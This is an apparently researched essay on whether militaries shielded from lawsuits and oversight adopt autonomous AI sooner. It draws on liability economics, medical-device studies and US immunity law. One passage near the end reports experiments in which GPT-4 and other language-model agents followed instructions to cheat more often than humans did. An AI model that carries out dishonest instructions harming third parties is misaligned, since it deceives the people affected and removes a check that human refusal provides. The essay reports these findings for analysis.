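# Whether military and intelligence bodies shielded from accountability adopt risky AI autonomy first

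## The claim and the terms it uses

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to search surveillance footage, propose targets, steer drones and run cyber operations. They have legal protections that hospitals, banks and carmakers mostly lack. People they harm can seldom sue them, they are allowed to keep their failures secret, and they never acknowledge some of their operations. Some lawyers and AI researchers suspect that these protections lead them to hand decisions to machines sooner, and with less testing, than more accountable organisations do, and that the resulting practices will later affect civilians.

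Accountability, in what follows, means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can impose a consequence, such as a judge who can award damages or a legislature that can cut a budget. A shield is a legal or practical protection that removes or weakens accountability. Three shields matter here:

- Sovereign immunity is the rule that nobody may sue a state unless the state consents. A soldier whom a faulty weapon injures on duty, for instance, generally cannot sue the US government.
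- Classification restricts information to cleared people who need it for their work, so the error rate of a targeting program may itself be a secret.
- Covert action is a state operation meant to influence events abroad while the state's role stays unacknowledged. For years the CIA's drone strikes in Pakistan had this status.

No shield is complete. Soldiers face courts martial, and some legislators and inspectors can read secret files.

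### Sullivan's argument

Scott Sullivan makes the clearest recent case for the claim in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* (2026). He is a critic fairly close to the military, since he teaches law at the US Military Academy at West Point and is helping to draft a manual on how international law applies to AI in war. He argues that competition rewards speed, other people bear the consequences of errors, and secrecy prevents correction.

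Sullivan's argument from competition is that an army gains from even a small edge in speed or precision and has to plan for the worst its enemy might field, so uncertainty about what AI can do becomes a reason to hurry. The main evidence is the AI Acceleration Strategy of the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025). In it, the department's leaders call adoption a race and tell staff to treat moving too slowly as a greater danger than fielding imperfectly aligned AI. Exercises that use AI too little face a funding review.

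Who bears the losses when a system fails is a separate question from the incentives to adopt it. A company that buys a bad hiring tool loses money and reputation and may be sued, whereas taxpayers pay for a failed weapons project, and people near the target are harmed when a targeting system errs. Sullivan adds that the law of war weighs expected civilian harm strike by strike and never in total, so a longer list of lawful targets permits more civilian deaths without anyone breaking a rule. Israeli tools such as Lavender helped raise the number of targets identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day, and Sullivan's point would apply even if every one of those targets was lawful.

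Mistakes in a classified system may never reach anyone outside who could correct them, whereas a judge notices when a chatbot invents a legal citation, and a rejected applicant can sue over a biased hiring tool. Even insiders often lack the facts. Sullivan cites military researchers who traced about half of all civilian harm incidents between 2007 and 2012 to misidentification, with confirmation bias a recurring cause. Commanders also have reasons to record a doubtful strike as a success.

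Two of Sullivan's examples fit the argument less well than others. One is a Ukrainian programme, run by the state-backed accelerator Brave1, that lets foreign companies try out weapons at the front. As Sullivan stresses, Ukrainian soldiers and civilians bear the risk, so the Ukrainian army's own people are harmed when a weapon fails. The foreign manufacturers, which are commercial firms, avoid that harm. The other example is the set of contracts, worth up to $200 million each, that the Pentagon signed with Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic in mid-2025. These may show a tolerance for waste, but they do not show that the military adopted generative AI first, since 40% of American adults had already used it by August 2024.

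That figure appears in *AI as Normal Technology*, the essay Sullivan's title plays on, which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly and safety worries hold back high-stakes uses. They found that about 50 applications that predict how individuals will behave, from criminal risk to insurance, mostly use simple statistical methods that are decades old. A sepsis prediction tool that did well in its developer's tests missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. General use of AI has grown a great deal since they wrote, though their argument mostly concerns settings where errors can do serious harm.

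Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their account because, they say, it involves classified capabilities and "unique dynamics" that need a deeper analysis. They leave open whether it fits the pattern they describe. Sullivan treats the exclusion as recognition that it does not, and the prediction of fast military adoption is his own. What they say about ordinary companies does support his prediction, however. Mines, steamboats and meatpackers all went through races to the bottom on safety while owners could push the cost of accidents onto others, and Narayanan and Kapoor hold that such races end once regulation makes the owners pay. If so, military status matters only as far as it changes who bears that cost.

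Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, examines the secrecy problem in more detail in Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, which describes one closed box inside another. The outer box is national security secrecy, which keeps decisions from the public and makes them hard for Congress and the courts to check. The inner box is the AI, since users and even programmers generally cannot see why a system made a given recommendation. Faiza Patel (2025), in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, adds that government lawyers may struggle to trace the data behind a contractor's model, and that legislators may not know what to investigate because they may not know that an autonomous system played a part in killing bystanders. Deeks, who also proposes reforms, worries that secrecy leads to sloppiness and groupthink, but does not accuse officials of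 bad faith. This is a reason to expect careless use to go uncorrected, but not, by itself, to expect early use.

### From decision support to AI agents

Autonomy is the degree to which a system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. The usual American definitions come from the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023). Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, says in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) that the 2012 original was the world's first policy on autonomous weapons.

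Decision support, in which AI proposes or ranks options and a person decides, leaves the most to people. An example is the Pentagon software that picks out threatening activity, and ultimately potential targets, in thousands of hours of drone footage.

A semi-autonomous weapon may steer itself, but it engages only targets that an operator has selected. Most of today's guided missiles are semi-autonomous. The operator may select a group, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, but "any tank of this model" is too broad to count as a selection under the directive.

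A supervised autonomous weapon picks its own targets while an operator watches and can stop it. The US Navy has deployed one, the Phalanx, since 1980. It is a rapid-fire gun that protects ships from missiles and aircraft. When more threats arrive than a person can track, the operator switches it to an automatic mode.

An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further human intervention once it is activated. The Pentagon includes supervised weapons such as the Phalanx in this category. Weapons that nobody watches after launch are more contentious. One example is Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles over an area, detects enemy radar and dives on the source.

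An AI agent pursues a goal through many steps, using software tools, and need not be a weapon. The company Scale AI promotes "agentic warfare", in which agents turn incoming data into plans and carry out some of them. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, finds it unclear where such agents would fit in the Pentagon's definitions. The directive excludes cyber tools and systems that are not weapons, so decision-support tools and many agents are not subject to its reviews. Yet the defence analyst Paul Scharre, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, expects the fastest and most dangerous adoption to be in cyberwarfare.

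More autonomy does not always mean more risk. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* argues that increasingly autonomous machines are not the main danger, since decision support also moves parts of human judgment into software. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) goes further and defines AI weapons by whether AI takes part in targeting, advising or deciding. A test of the claim that looked only at weapons that fire by themselves would miss much of what worries the claim's advocates.

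### Three claims that can fail separately

The timing claim is that shielded bodies deploy highly autonomous AI earlier than comparable bodies do. It would be false if accountable bodies with a similar need deployed it first, or if heavily shielded agencies deployed it no earlier than less shielded ones working beside them.

Some evidence suggests that an institution can be hard to sue and still be timid about its own rules. Tan reads the directive as meaning that the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and knows of no report to the contrary, though the Pentagon has never said so directly. Horowitz recalls that many people inside the Pentagon wrongly believed the 2012 policy prohibited autonomous weapons, and thinks that such misreadings still slow adoption. *Engines of Power* (2021) compares AI with electricity, whose military uses even the sharpest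 observers could not foresee twenty years after the dynamo, and predicts a similarly drawn-out course for AI in armed forces. That forecast predates the full-scale war in Ukraine and the current generation of AI models, so the paper's history now deserves more weight than its prediction.

The care claim is that shielded bodies test less, or tolerate more error, than bodies that must answer for harm. It does not depend on how early a body adopts a system. The Navy, for example, adopted the Phalanx early and, by Horowitz's account, has used it safely for decades. It would count against the care claim if shielded agencies had a record of testing as hard as an outside regulator would demand and holding back systems that failed.

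The Department of Defense directive requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to pass realistic testing. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three before fielding. But the deputy secretary can waive those approvals for urgent military need, and Patel points out that the directive does not specify what counts as "appropriate levels of human judgment", its central requirement, or who decides. The executive can also change the rules easily. In June 2026 the Trump administration gave the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the defence secretary in a letter what would protect troops and allies if the revision compressed testing.

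The care claim is hard to test for two reasons. First, an agency that hides its failures looks the same to the public as one that has none, so a clean public record proves little either way. But treating every clean record as concealment would make the claim unfalsifiable. Better evidence comes from what an agency tested, who could stop a deployment, and what later leaks, inspections and declassified files revealed. Second, care means something different in combat. Under the directive, minimising failure means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and a ship's defences can also get people killed by responding too slowly.

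The spillover claim is that military and intelligence practice spreads to civilian life. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that military safety standards can set precedents for judging civilian systems in which failure is dangerous, so lower standards for weapons may lead to lower standards elsewhere. The paper acknowledges that influence also runs the other way. The spillover claim would fail if civilian regulators kept their own thresholds, as Narayanan and Kapoor say aviation regulators have done with AI. It would look weaker if influence ran mainly from civilian to military use, and the Pentagon did buy its chatbots from companies that already sold them to the public. Tools and standards need separate treatment because a military can adopt civilian software while its own practices spread to civilian life.

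### What "first" has to mean

For the timing claim, an early adopter is a body that puts a technology to real use before comparable bodies with a similar need for it. Comparable bodies could include police forces that fly similar drones, companies that defend their networks against the same intruders, and foreign armies that work under weaker secrecy. The Phalanx, which defends warships against missiles, was bound to appear in a navy first because only navies need it, so its date is not evidence about the effect of lawsuits or secrecy.

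Sullivan's main civilian contrast is health care, where doctors can face liability for relying on AI that is not yet standard practice. Commanders differ from doctors in this respect, but they also have an enemy and may lose a battle by delaying, so we cannot tell from this contrast how much of the military's haste comes from legal protection. Accountable bodies are not always cautious. The self-driving car companies Cruise and Uber both faced lawsuits and regulators, and both moved aggressively or with lax safety before they suffered the consequences. Private companies can also be shielded in practice, without a statute, when nobody can easily trace a harm to a product, as with social media.

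War and rivalry are the most serious alternative explanation, because they could produce early adoption without any shield from accountability. The simplest example is jamming, since a remotely piloted drone that loses its radio link needs some autonomy to finish its mission. Horowitz cites this problem in Ukraine, and the prospect of unreliable communications in a Pacific war, as reasons to build autonomous weapons. An army fully liable for every mistake would face the same pressure. Part of Sullivan's own argument also applies without shields, since competition rewards speed whether or not anyone can sue. Only the points about displaced costs and secrecy depend on shields. Scharre doubts that there is an arms race in spending, given that AI takes up roughly 1% of the US defence budget. He sees a competition over which organisational culture can absorb the technology.

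The two explanations predict different things. If rivalry drives adoption, autonomy should appear first against capable enemies, where jamming is heavy and decisions must be made in seconds, and agencies facing the same threat should adopt it at about the same pace whatever their legal position. If shields from accountability drive it, the more protected of two agencies in the same conflict should adopt it sooner. Adoption should also be strong even against weak opponents whose civilians have no way to complain, and should slow when a court ruling or a disclosure reduces the protection. Both forces may well operate together, with war giving agencies a motive and the shield removing a constraint. Separating their effects requires cases in which the threat stays roughly constant while the degree of protection varies.

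## How freedom from penalties changes the decision to deploy

Economists had long studied people who do not pay for the harm they cause before anyone applied the idea to military AI. In the standard case, someone causes an accident and cannot afford to pay for the damage. Lawyers call this person judgment proof because the victim can win in court and still collect almost nothing. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) models mathematically how such a person decides whether to take up a risky activity and how carefully to carry it out.

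### An injurer who cannot pay

In the model, a person or firm chooses a level of care, x, which Shavell measures by its cost. More care lowers the probability of an accident, p(x), though each extra unit lowers it by less than the one before. An accident causes a loss, L. The efficient level of care minimizes the total expected cost to society, x + p(x)L, which happens when the last dollar spent on care prevents one dollar of expected loss.

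Under strict liability, injurers must pay for every accident they cause, whether or not they were at fault. But if an injurer's assets, y, are smaller than the loss, L, a court can take only y. An injurer who cares only about average costs will then take too little care, because they will minimise x + p(x)y, where x is the cost of care and p(x) is the probability of an accident. In Shavell's example, someone with $30,000 treats a $100,000 judgment exactly like a $30,000 one.

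In an invented example, the chance of an accident is p(x) = 1/(2 + x), where x is the amount of care, and an accident causes a loss of L = 100. Efficient care is 8 units, which leaves a 10% chance of an accident and a total cost of 18 (8 for care and 10 in expected losses). An injurer with assets of 25 takes only 3 units of care, which doubles the chance of an accident to 20%. An injurer with assets of 4 or less takes no care and has a 50% chance of an accident.

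The same injurer will also take up activities that are not worth their full cost. With assets of 25, it expects to spend 3 on care and lose 5 in court, so it will go ahead with anything worth more than 8. The true cost is 23, the 3 spent on care plus 20 in expected harm. Shavell gives the example of an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is considering a nuclear plant, where an accident could cost billions. The utility may build a plant it should not build and then spend too little on safety. For military AI, the timing claim concerns the decision to build, and the care claim concerns spending on safety.

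The results change under a negligence rule, because injurers are then not liable if they took the required care. In the invented example, that care costs 8 and removes all risk of a judgment, so anyone with assets above 25 will choose it. A penalty slightly above a quarter of the harm is therefore enough to produce full care. Even a modest sanction, such as a stalled career, might be enough to get careful testing from an agency that courts cannot seriously punish, but only if somebody can check whether the agency met the standard.

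A negligence rule does much less than strict liability to limit the amount of risky activity, because parties who take due care pay nothing for the accidents they still cause. Shavell makes the same criticism of safety regulation. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons also has this weakness, since it requires no payment for the civilian harm that a properly approved weapon causes.

A state with immunity also differs from a firm without assets because it has the money to pay damages but withholds its consent to be sued. It may therefore lose nothing in court, whereas a firm near bankruptcy can still lose everything it owns. In Shavell's model, liability is the only reason to take care, so a fully immune agency would take none. That prediction is wrong for armed forces, which can lose soldiers, equipment and battles, and whose officers can lose their jobs. These losses have to be added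 to the model before it can be usefully applied to an army.

Shavell's injurer also keeps the whole benefit of the activity, whereas most of the benefit of defence goes to the public. An agency that isn't liable for the harm it does and doesn't collect the full value of the protection it provides could deploy too little as well as too much. Secrecy further weakens deterrence by making harm less likely to be detected, because a penalty that is rarely imposed deters about as poorly as a small one.

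Shavell's remedies only partly fit a state. Compulsory insurance charges a firm for the expected cost of its accidents through the premium, but if the insurer cannot observe how careful the firm is, full coverage removes the firm's reason to take care. An outside insurer would have great trouble observing a classified targeting program. Courts can also extend liability to a richer party with some control over whoever caused the harm. For military AI, the obvious candidate is the contractor, although contractors have legal protections of their own.

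### A worked example of timing

Shavell's model does not cover timing, which is easy to add. Suppose an agency can start using a new system in any year, and the system yields benefits worth 40 a year. In year 0 it has a 10% chance of a serious failure, and engineers halve that chance every year through testing, whether or not the agency is using the system. A failure causes losses of 1,000 to outsiders and 100 to the agency. The agency starts in the first year when the benefit exceeds the loss it expects to bear.

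A fully accountable agency counts the whole loss of 1,100. It expects to lose 110 in year 0 and 55 in year 1, both more than the yearly benefit of 40, so it waits until year 2, when the expected loss falls to 27.5. An agency that bears only 5% of the outside harm counts a loss of 150, so it expects to lose only 15 in year 0 and deploys at once. In the two years when only the shielded agency uses the system, benefits total 80 and expected losses total 165, of which outsiders bear 150.

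If a failure could sink one of the agency's ships, its own loss might be 4,000 instead of 100. The accountable agency would then count a total loss of 5,000 and the shielded one 4,050, and both would wait until year 4.

| Year | Chance of failure | Accountable, own loss 100 | Shielded, own loss 100 | Accountable, own loss 4,000 | Shielded, own loss 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 110 | **15** | 500 | 405 |
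| 1 | 5% | 55 | 7.5 | 250 | 202.5 |
| 2 | 2.5% | **27.5** | 3.8 | 125 | 101.3 |
| 3 | 1.25% | 13.8 | 1.9 | 62.5 | 50.6 |
| 4 | 0.625% | 6.9 | 0.9 | **31.3** | **25.3** |

The table gives the loss that each agency expects to bear in a year, and bold type marks the year in which it deploys.

Shields from accountability should matter most where the harm falls on outsiders. They should make a large difference to the use of software that nominates targets in a foreign city, or of a cyber tool that might spread into other people's networks, but little difference to the use of an autopilot that carries the agency's own crews. For the Ukrainian army, the front-line trials that Sullivan describes are closer to the autopilot case.

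This could be tested by comparing software that the same air force buys during the same war. If immunity matters, the air force should test software whose failures could kill its own pilots harder, and field it later, than equally unreliable software that endangers only strangers. Rivalry with the enemy would not by itself explain that difference if the two kinds of software had similar military value.

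In the example, greater accountability delays deployment only when it pushes the agency's share of the outside harm past a threshold. The agency deploys at once if it bears less than 30% of that harm, waits one year if it bears between 30% and 70%, and waits two years above 70%. Raising its share from 5% to 25% would therefore not delay deployment, though it would give the agency somewhat more reason to be careful. So a reform that makes a well-protected agency slightly easier to sue could easily fail to change when it deploys.

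If an enemy offensive raises the system's value from 40 to 120 a year, even the fully accountable agency deploys in year 0, because its expected loss is 110. Early deployment is therefore weak evidence that immunity influenced the decision, unless we also know roughly what the system was worth to the agency.

The assumption that waiting halves the failure rate is also convenient, because some faults appear only in real use and waiting does not remove them. An accountable agency might therefore begin with a small trial where a failure would hurt few people.

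### Whether governments respond to damages

The law professor Daryl Levinson argued in 2000 that paying damages does not deter an agency as it deters a firm, contrary to what the argument so far has assumed. Damages reduce a firm's profits, but a government pays them with taxpayers' money, and its leaders care about votes. A policy that harms a few people and pleases many can win votes even after the government has paid for the harm.

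Rosenthal, in *A Theory of Governmental Damages Liability*, repeats one of Levinson's examples before disputing the conclusion. Ten citizens vote on a regulation that gives six of them $2,000 each and costs the other four $4,000 each, for a total benefit of $12,000 and a total harm of $16,000. The government must compensate the losers in full, and all ten citizens split the bill equally, paying $1,600 each. The six winners still gain $400 each, so they vote for the regulation. Levinson added that compensation may even lead to more violations, because it buys off people who would otherwise have opposed them.

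If Levinson is right, making an army pay damages for its mistakes might not slow deployment, and immunity from damages would be a poor explanation for hasty deployment.

Rosenthal first read Levinson while serving as a senior official in Chicago's city government, and agreed that officials think about votes. City lawyers sometimes wrote in their briefs that heavy liability would force cities to cut police or fire services. Rosenthal used to delete the argument because no politician would propose such cuts. But the city also spent a great deal on risk managers and on lawyers who fought claims, which makes little sense if damages do not matter to politicians. In 2007, Rosenthal explained this spending by arguing that officials cannot use money paid to plaintiffs to win support. Damages therefore hurt officials politically, which gives them a reason to prevent accidents.

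Rosenthal's main evidence is that the federal government and 49 states have passed laws protecting themselves from many damages claims. Legislators who did not mind paying would have had little reason to pass these laws, especially since trial lawyers lobby against them and almost nobody outside government lobbies for them. Congress similarly limited what it paid after an explosion and fire at Texas City. The Supreme Court held the federal government immune, and Congress voted to compensate the victims anyway, but it capped each claim at $25,000. It paid $17.1 million in total for losses of at least $300 million.

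This is good evidence that politicians dislike paying damages, but weaker evidence that having to pay makes them spend more on safety, since they can pass another immunity law instead. Rosenthal accepts that the size of the effect is unpredictable, because money for safety has other political uses and a harmful policy may be popular enough to justify the damages. The incentive to spend on safety should be clearest when prevention is cheap, an accident is likely and the damages are large relative to the budget that pays them. New York City paid about $70 million to victims of police misconduct between 1994 and 1996, an amount that would be tiny relative to the Pentagon's budget.

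The dispute matters less for people whom a state harms abroad. They usually cannot sue and do not vote in its elections, so under either theory the agency faces little penalty unless voters at home or allied governments take up their cause. Soldiers and citizens are better protected because elected officials may punish an agency for harming them even when no court will, but officials and voters must first find out about the harm. Rosenthal points out that people suing for damages did not uncover Watergate or the Iran-Contra affair. If political exposure is the main restraint on a government, secrecy may protect an agency more than immunity does.

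### What liability did to medical technology

Medicine offers better data than the military on how liability affects new technology, because the liability of American doctors and device makers has risen and fallen at identifiable dates. The economists Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo have studied the effects of those changes in a series of papers, with mixed results.

Galasso and Luo's *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* (2019) examines a sudden rise in liability risk for companies that supplied materials for medical implants. Vitek, the leading maker of jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after its products failed. As in the problem Shavell described, the company that had caused the harm could not pay, so patients sued DuPont, which had supplied the polymer and had plenty of money. Suppliers of silicone for breast implants faced a similar wave of lawsuits. Large chemical companies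 earned little from implants of any kind, and many stopped selling to implant makers altogether.

The researchers used all US medical device patents applied for from 1985 to 1995 to compare implants with other devices before and after Vitek's bankruptcy. They left out jaw and breast implants, whose own failures might have discouraged inventors. Implant patenting fell by 36% relative to other devices. The two groups had followed similar trends before 1990, and American firms cut back more than foreign firms, which had better access to foreign suppliers. Patenting of the polymers did not fall. In 1998 Congress exempted suppliers from liability if they took no part in designing or making the implants, and implant patenting gradually recovered four to five years later.

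Galasso and Luo put the cost of the lost devices at $4.1 billion a year or more. That figure leaves out the harm patients avoided because fewer received faulty implants, so it does not show that the lawsuits did more harm than good. They expect the same mechanism to operate in AI and robotics, where small firms also depend on large suppliers of general-purpose products. A company that sells an AI model to millions of customers might drop a small military market if that market brought most of its legal risk. Protecting contractors could therefore speed up military adoption even if generals never considered lawsuits.

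In an earlier paper, *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2016), Galasso and Luo found the opposite effect when they studied caps on what patients can win for pain and suffering. Between 1985 and 2005, 25 states introduced, removed or reinstated such caps. The researchers compared each state's patenting with and without a cap, adjusting for nationwide changes from year to year. Caps were associated with about 14% fewer patents for medical instruments, or about four fewer a year at the median. Most of the decline came after five years. It was much larger in surgery and orthopaedics, where patients sue often, than in dentistry. Patents for measuring instruments with no medical use did not decline.

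Doctors who fear lawsuits buy equipment that makes accidents less likely. When a cap on damages reduces that fear, they buy less of this equipment, and its inventors lose customers. In Galasso and Luo's model, a doctor weighs a device's benefit to the patient against its risk multiplied by the cost of a malpractice claim. Lowering that cost raises demand for devices that are riskier but more effective, and reduces demand for devices whose main attraction is safety. Where existing practice is dangerous, the loss of demand for safer devices outweighs the gain for riskier ones.

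Armies already kill civilians by mistake without AI, but the worked example treated the alternative to the new system as doing nothing. Suppose the people now doing the job have a 12% chance of a serious failure each year, the new system has a 10% chance, and the costs of failure are the original 1,000 and 100. The system also costs 10 a year more than it saves. Adopting it reduces the fully accountable agency's expected annual loss by 22, which is more than the added cost, so the agency adopts it. The shielded agency would reduce its expected loss by only 3, so it keeps its current methods.

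Freedom from penalties should therefore lead an agency to adopt tools sooner if they help it do its work at some risk to outsiders, and later if they mainly protect outsiders. A shielded army might be quick to adopt software that finds targets but slow to adopt software that checks for civilians. The simple claim that shielded bodies adopt AI first does not distinguish between these two kinds of software.

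Galasso and Luo, in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, study the new products that leading medical device firms brought to market. This is a closer measure of deployment than patents, since an invention may reach patients years after it is patented, or never. After patients sued, both the sued firms and other firms selling the same kind of device introduced fewer new products in that category, but not in others, and they kept patenting. So liability can delay the release of a product while research continues, which is roughly what the timing claim predicts for accountable organisations. The finding does not show how an army would respond, because device makers face no military adversary and answer to the Food and Drug Administration as well as to the courts.

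### When the machine weakens responsibility

Cause and effect may also run the other way, with autonomy weakening accountability. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in his 2007 essay *Killer Robots* that a sufficiently autonomous weapon could leave nobody to blame for a war crime. If such a weapon decided to bomb soldiers who had surrendered, its programmers could fairly say that they designed it to make choices they could not foresee. The officer who sent it would not have chosen the target or been able to predict it. Blaming the machine would achieve nothing, because nothing we could do to it would count as punishment. Sparrow concluded that using these weapons would be unjust, because a just war requires that somebody can be held responsible for the deaths.

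Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. It is a serious problem for assigning blame but a smaller one for incentives, because strict liability does not require finding anyone at fault. A legislature could make the state pay whenever its weapon killed unlawfully. Sparrow considered holding the commander responsible for whatever the machine does, but thought this unfair to someone who cannot control it. That objection has some force for an individual officer but very little for a government that chose to buy the weapon. A state could close much of the gap by accepting liability, so its immunity helps keep the gap open.

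People may also behave worse for psychological reasons when a machine carries out the act for them, even if they have no legal immunity and everyone knows who gave the instruction. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested this in 13 experiments in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. In the main task, participants saw ten rolls of a die and reported the results. They earned one cent for each one they reported and six cents for each six, so they could earn more by lying.

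When people reported the rolls themselves, 95% were honest. When they had to write explicit rules telling a machine what to report for each roll, about 75% were honest. When they chose the data that would train the machine, about half were. Others only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", and about 15% chose complete accuracy. The results were almost the same whether people had to delegate or could choose whether to.

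The dial exaggerates the contrast somewhat, because Köbis and colleagues counted every setting short of full accuracy as at least partial cheating. But the finding also held when they used the numbers reported. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research, says in its summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, that between a third and a half of the people who cheated in this way cheated as much as they could. The machines in these experiments were simple algorithms, so the result does not depend on how good AI was at the time. Vague instructions seem to make cheating easier because people don't have to spell out, even to themselves, what they are asking for. An officer who asks a targeting system for more targets, without saying how much error to accept, gives a similarly vague instruction.

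Human subordinates can also take the blame, so the researchers asked 390 people to write instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for an AI model. In the die game, participants did not request significantly more cheating from the AI than from the human. In a second game, where they declared earnings that the researchers taxed for the Red Cross, they aimed to declare 83% of their income through the AI and 85% through the human. An agency that already works through subordinates and contractors may therefore gain little extra moral distance by using AI.

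When told to cheat as much as possible in the die game, 93% of the agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4 complied, compared with 42% of the humans. In the tax game, the figures were 61% and 26%. The humans who refused gave up a bonus. General reminders about honesty did little to change how most models behaved. An explicit ban on the particular form of cheating, added to the end of the user's instructions, worked best. The models, which also included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, are now well out of date, and newer ones may refuse more or less often.

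When armed forces delegate to AI, losing soldiers who might refuse an order may matter more than the distance between commanders and the act. Soldiers have a duty to disobey plainly criminal orders, and some do, which restrains commanders even in wars that no court will examine. An AI system refuses only if somebody has built it to refuse, and the commander's own organisation may control that choice. The findings may not carry over to armed forces, however, because the participants were deciding about a few cents or a small donation rather than whether to kill, and they had no commanding officer, no training in the law of war and no enemy.

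Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on the situation. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people behaved better after delegating in a game where a group must contribute enough to avert a shared loss. Most of the earlier research it reviews suggests the opposite, including an experiment in which people chose human agents who would give the least to others. A military system built to protect a whole coalition might encourage more cooperation than one that lets a single unit shift its risks onto strangers.

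If delegating decisions to a machine weakens responsibility, accountable organisations may gain the most from it, because a police force or company facing a lawsuit might benefit from being able to blame the machine. An agency that nobody can sue has little need to do so. This would encourage accountable bodies to adopt early too, and would narrow the difference in timing that Shavell's model predicts.

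## Sovereign immunity and the rules that stop lawsuits

Until 1946, people injured by careless US federal employees could not sue the government and could only ask Congress to pass a private bill awarding them money. That year Congress passed the Federal Tort Claims Act, which makes the United States liable for its employees' torts much as a private employer would be. A tort is a civil wrong, such as careless driving, for which a court can award damages. *The Federal Tort Claims Act (FTCA)*, an overview for Congress by Contino and Kuersten (2023), reports that the government paid about $525 million under the act in the 2022 fiscal year. The United States has given up much of its immunity, but the act's exceptions cover most of what armed forces do in war.

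Federal employees have their own protection. When someone sues an employee over something done as part of the job, the government usually replaces the employee as defendant, and the exceptions that protect the government then apply to the claim.

### What the exceptions take back

The broadest exception covers "discretionary functions". Courts ask whether the employee had a choice and whether that choice could involve public policy, such as weighing safety against cost. If both are true, the suit fails even if the employee abused that discretion. The exception has defeated claims over radiation, asbestos and Agent Orange.

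Whether a suit can proceed depends largely on how the agency worded its own rules. In *Berkovitz*, a child caught polio from a vaccine that regulators had licensed without first receiving the test data that the law required. The Supreme Court let the suit proceed because officials had no discretion to skip that step. In *Rich*, members of a prison gang stabbed an inmate. The suit failed because the rules allowed officials to house him away from the gang but did not require it.

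The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons sets some firm requirements and leaves other decisions to officials' judgment. If officials fielded a weapon without any of the testing the directive requires, a victim could cite *Berkovitz*. If they tested it and accepted a 5% error rate, or decided that a certain amount of supervision was "appropriate", the case would look more like *Rich*. An agency therefore becomes harder to sue when it writes vaguer rules for itself. Nothing suggests that the administration ordered the current rewrite for this reason, but the new wording will affect victims' chances in court.

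Another exception bars any claim "arising in a foreign country". It applies when the injury happened abroad, even if the mistake that caused it was made in the United States. Contino and Kuersten describe a family who blamed Air Force officials in California for approving their move to a base in Spain with poor medical facilities, where their daughter was born prematurely and injured. The court dismissed the suit because the injury happened in Spain. By the same reasoning, nobody could sue under the act over a programming error in Virginia that killed someone in Yemen.

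The combatant activities exception bars claims that arise from fighting in wartime, and it can apply to injuries at home. After the 1991 Gulf War, an Army sergeant sued over his child's birth defects, which he attributed to toxins in Saudi Arabia and to the Army's medications. The court ruled that the claim arose from wartime activities.

The act also doesn't allow claims based on strict liability, a limit that is especially awkward for AI. In *Laird v. Nelms*, a 1972 case about damage from military sonic booms, the Supreme Court ruled that victims must show a negligent or wrongful act. If a system fails in a way that no reasonable official could have foreseen, the victim gets nothing. Using strict liability to close Sparrow's responsibility gap would therefore require a new law.

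The Supreme Court created the rule against suits by service members in 1950, in *Feres v. United States*; it does not appear in the statute. The rule bars service members from suing the government for injuries "incident to" military service. One of the claimants in *Feres* was a soldier in whom an Army surgeon had left a towel 30 inches long. Courts justify the rule mainly by the need for discipline and by the benefits that injured soldiers and bereaved families already receive.

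Lower courts read the *Feres* rule very broadly. Air Force Staff Sergeant Cameron Beck was off duty, riding his motorcycle home to lunch, when a civilian government employee who was looking at her phone turned in front of him and killed him. The courts dismissed his widow's suit, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in November 2025. Sotomayor (2025), in *Beck v. United States*, called such results "deeply unfair" but left the remedy to Congress, which in 2019 had authorised payments for some military malpractice without lifting the ban on suits. Justice Clarence Thomas would have heard the case, and pointed out that the act's military exception covers only combat in wartime. If *Feres* bars a suit over the death of an off-duty motorcyclist, the family of a soldier killed on duty by a faulty weapon has no realistic chance of suing the government.

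*Feres* may still encourage haste less than the foreign country exception does, because an army has its own reasons to keep its soldiers alive.

### Contractors, and what *Hencely* means for AI suppliers

Private companies do not share the government's immunity, but for decades courts gave military contractors something close to it. The leading case is *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988). A Marine pilot drowned after a helicopter crash, and his father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inward, not outward as the government's contract required. The Supreme Court ruled that a supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of the dangers.

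In *Saleh v. Titan* (2009), the federal appeals court in Washington extended *Boyle*'s protection from equipment to services. Former detainees at Abu Ghraib prison in Iraq had sued companies that supplied interpreters and interrogators. The court blocked tort claims against any contractor that was "integrated into combatant activities" under military command, and other appeals courts adopted similar rules. A contractor could then escape a lawsuit even after disobeying the military.

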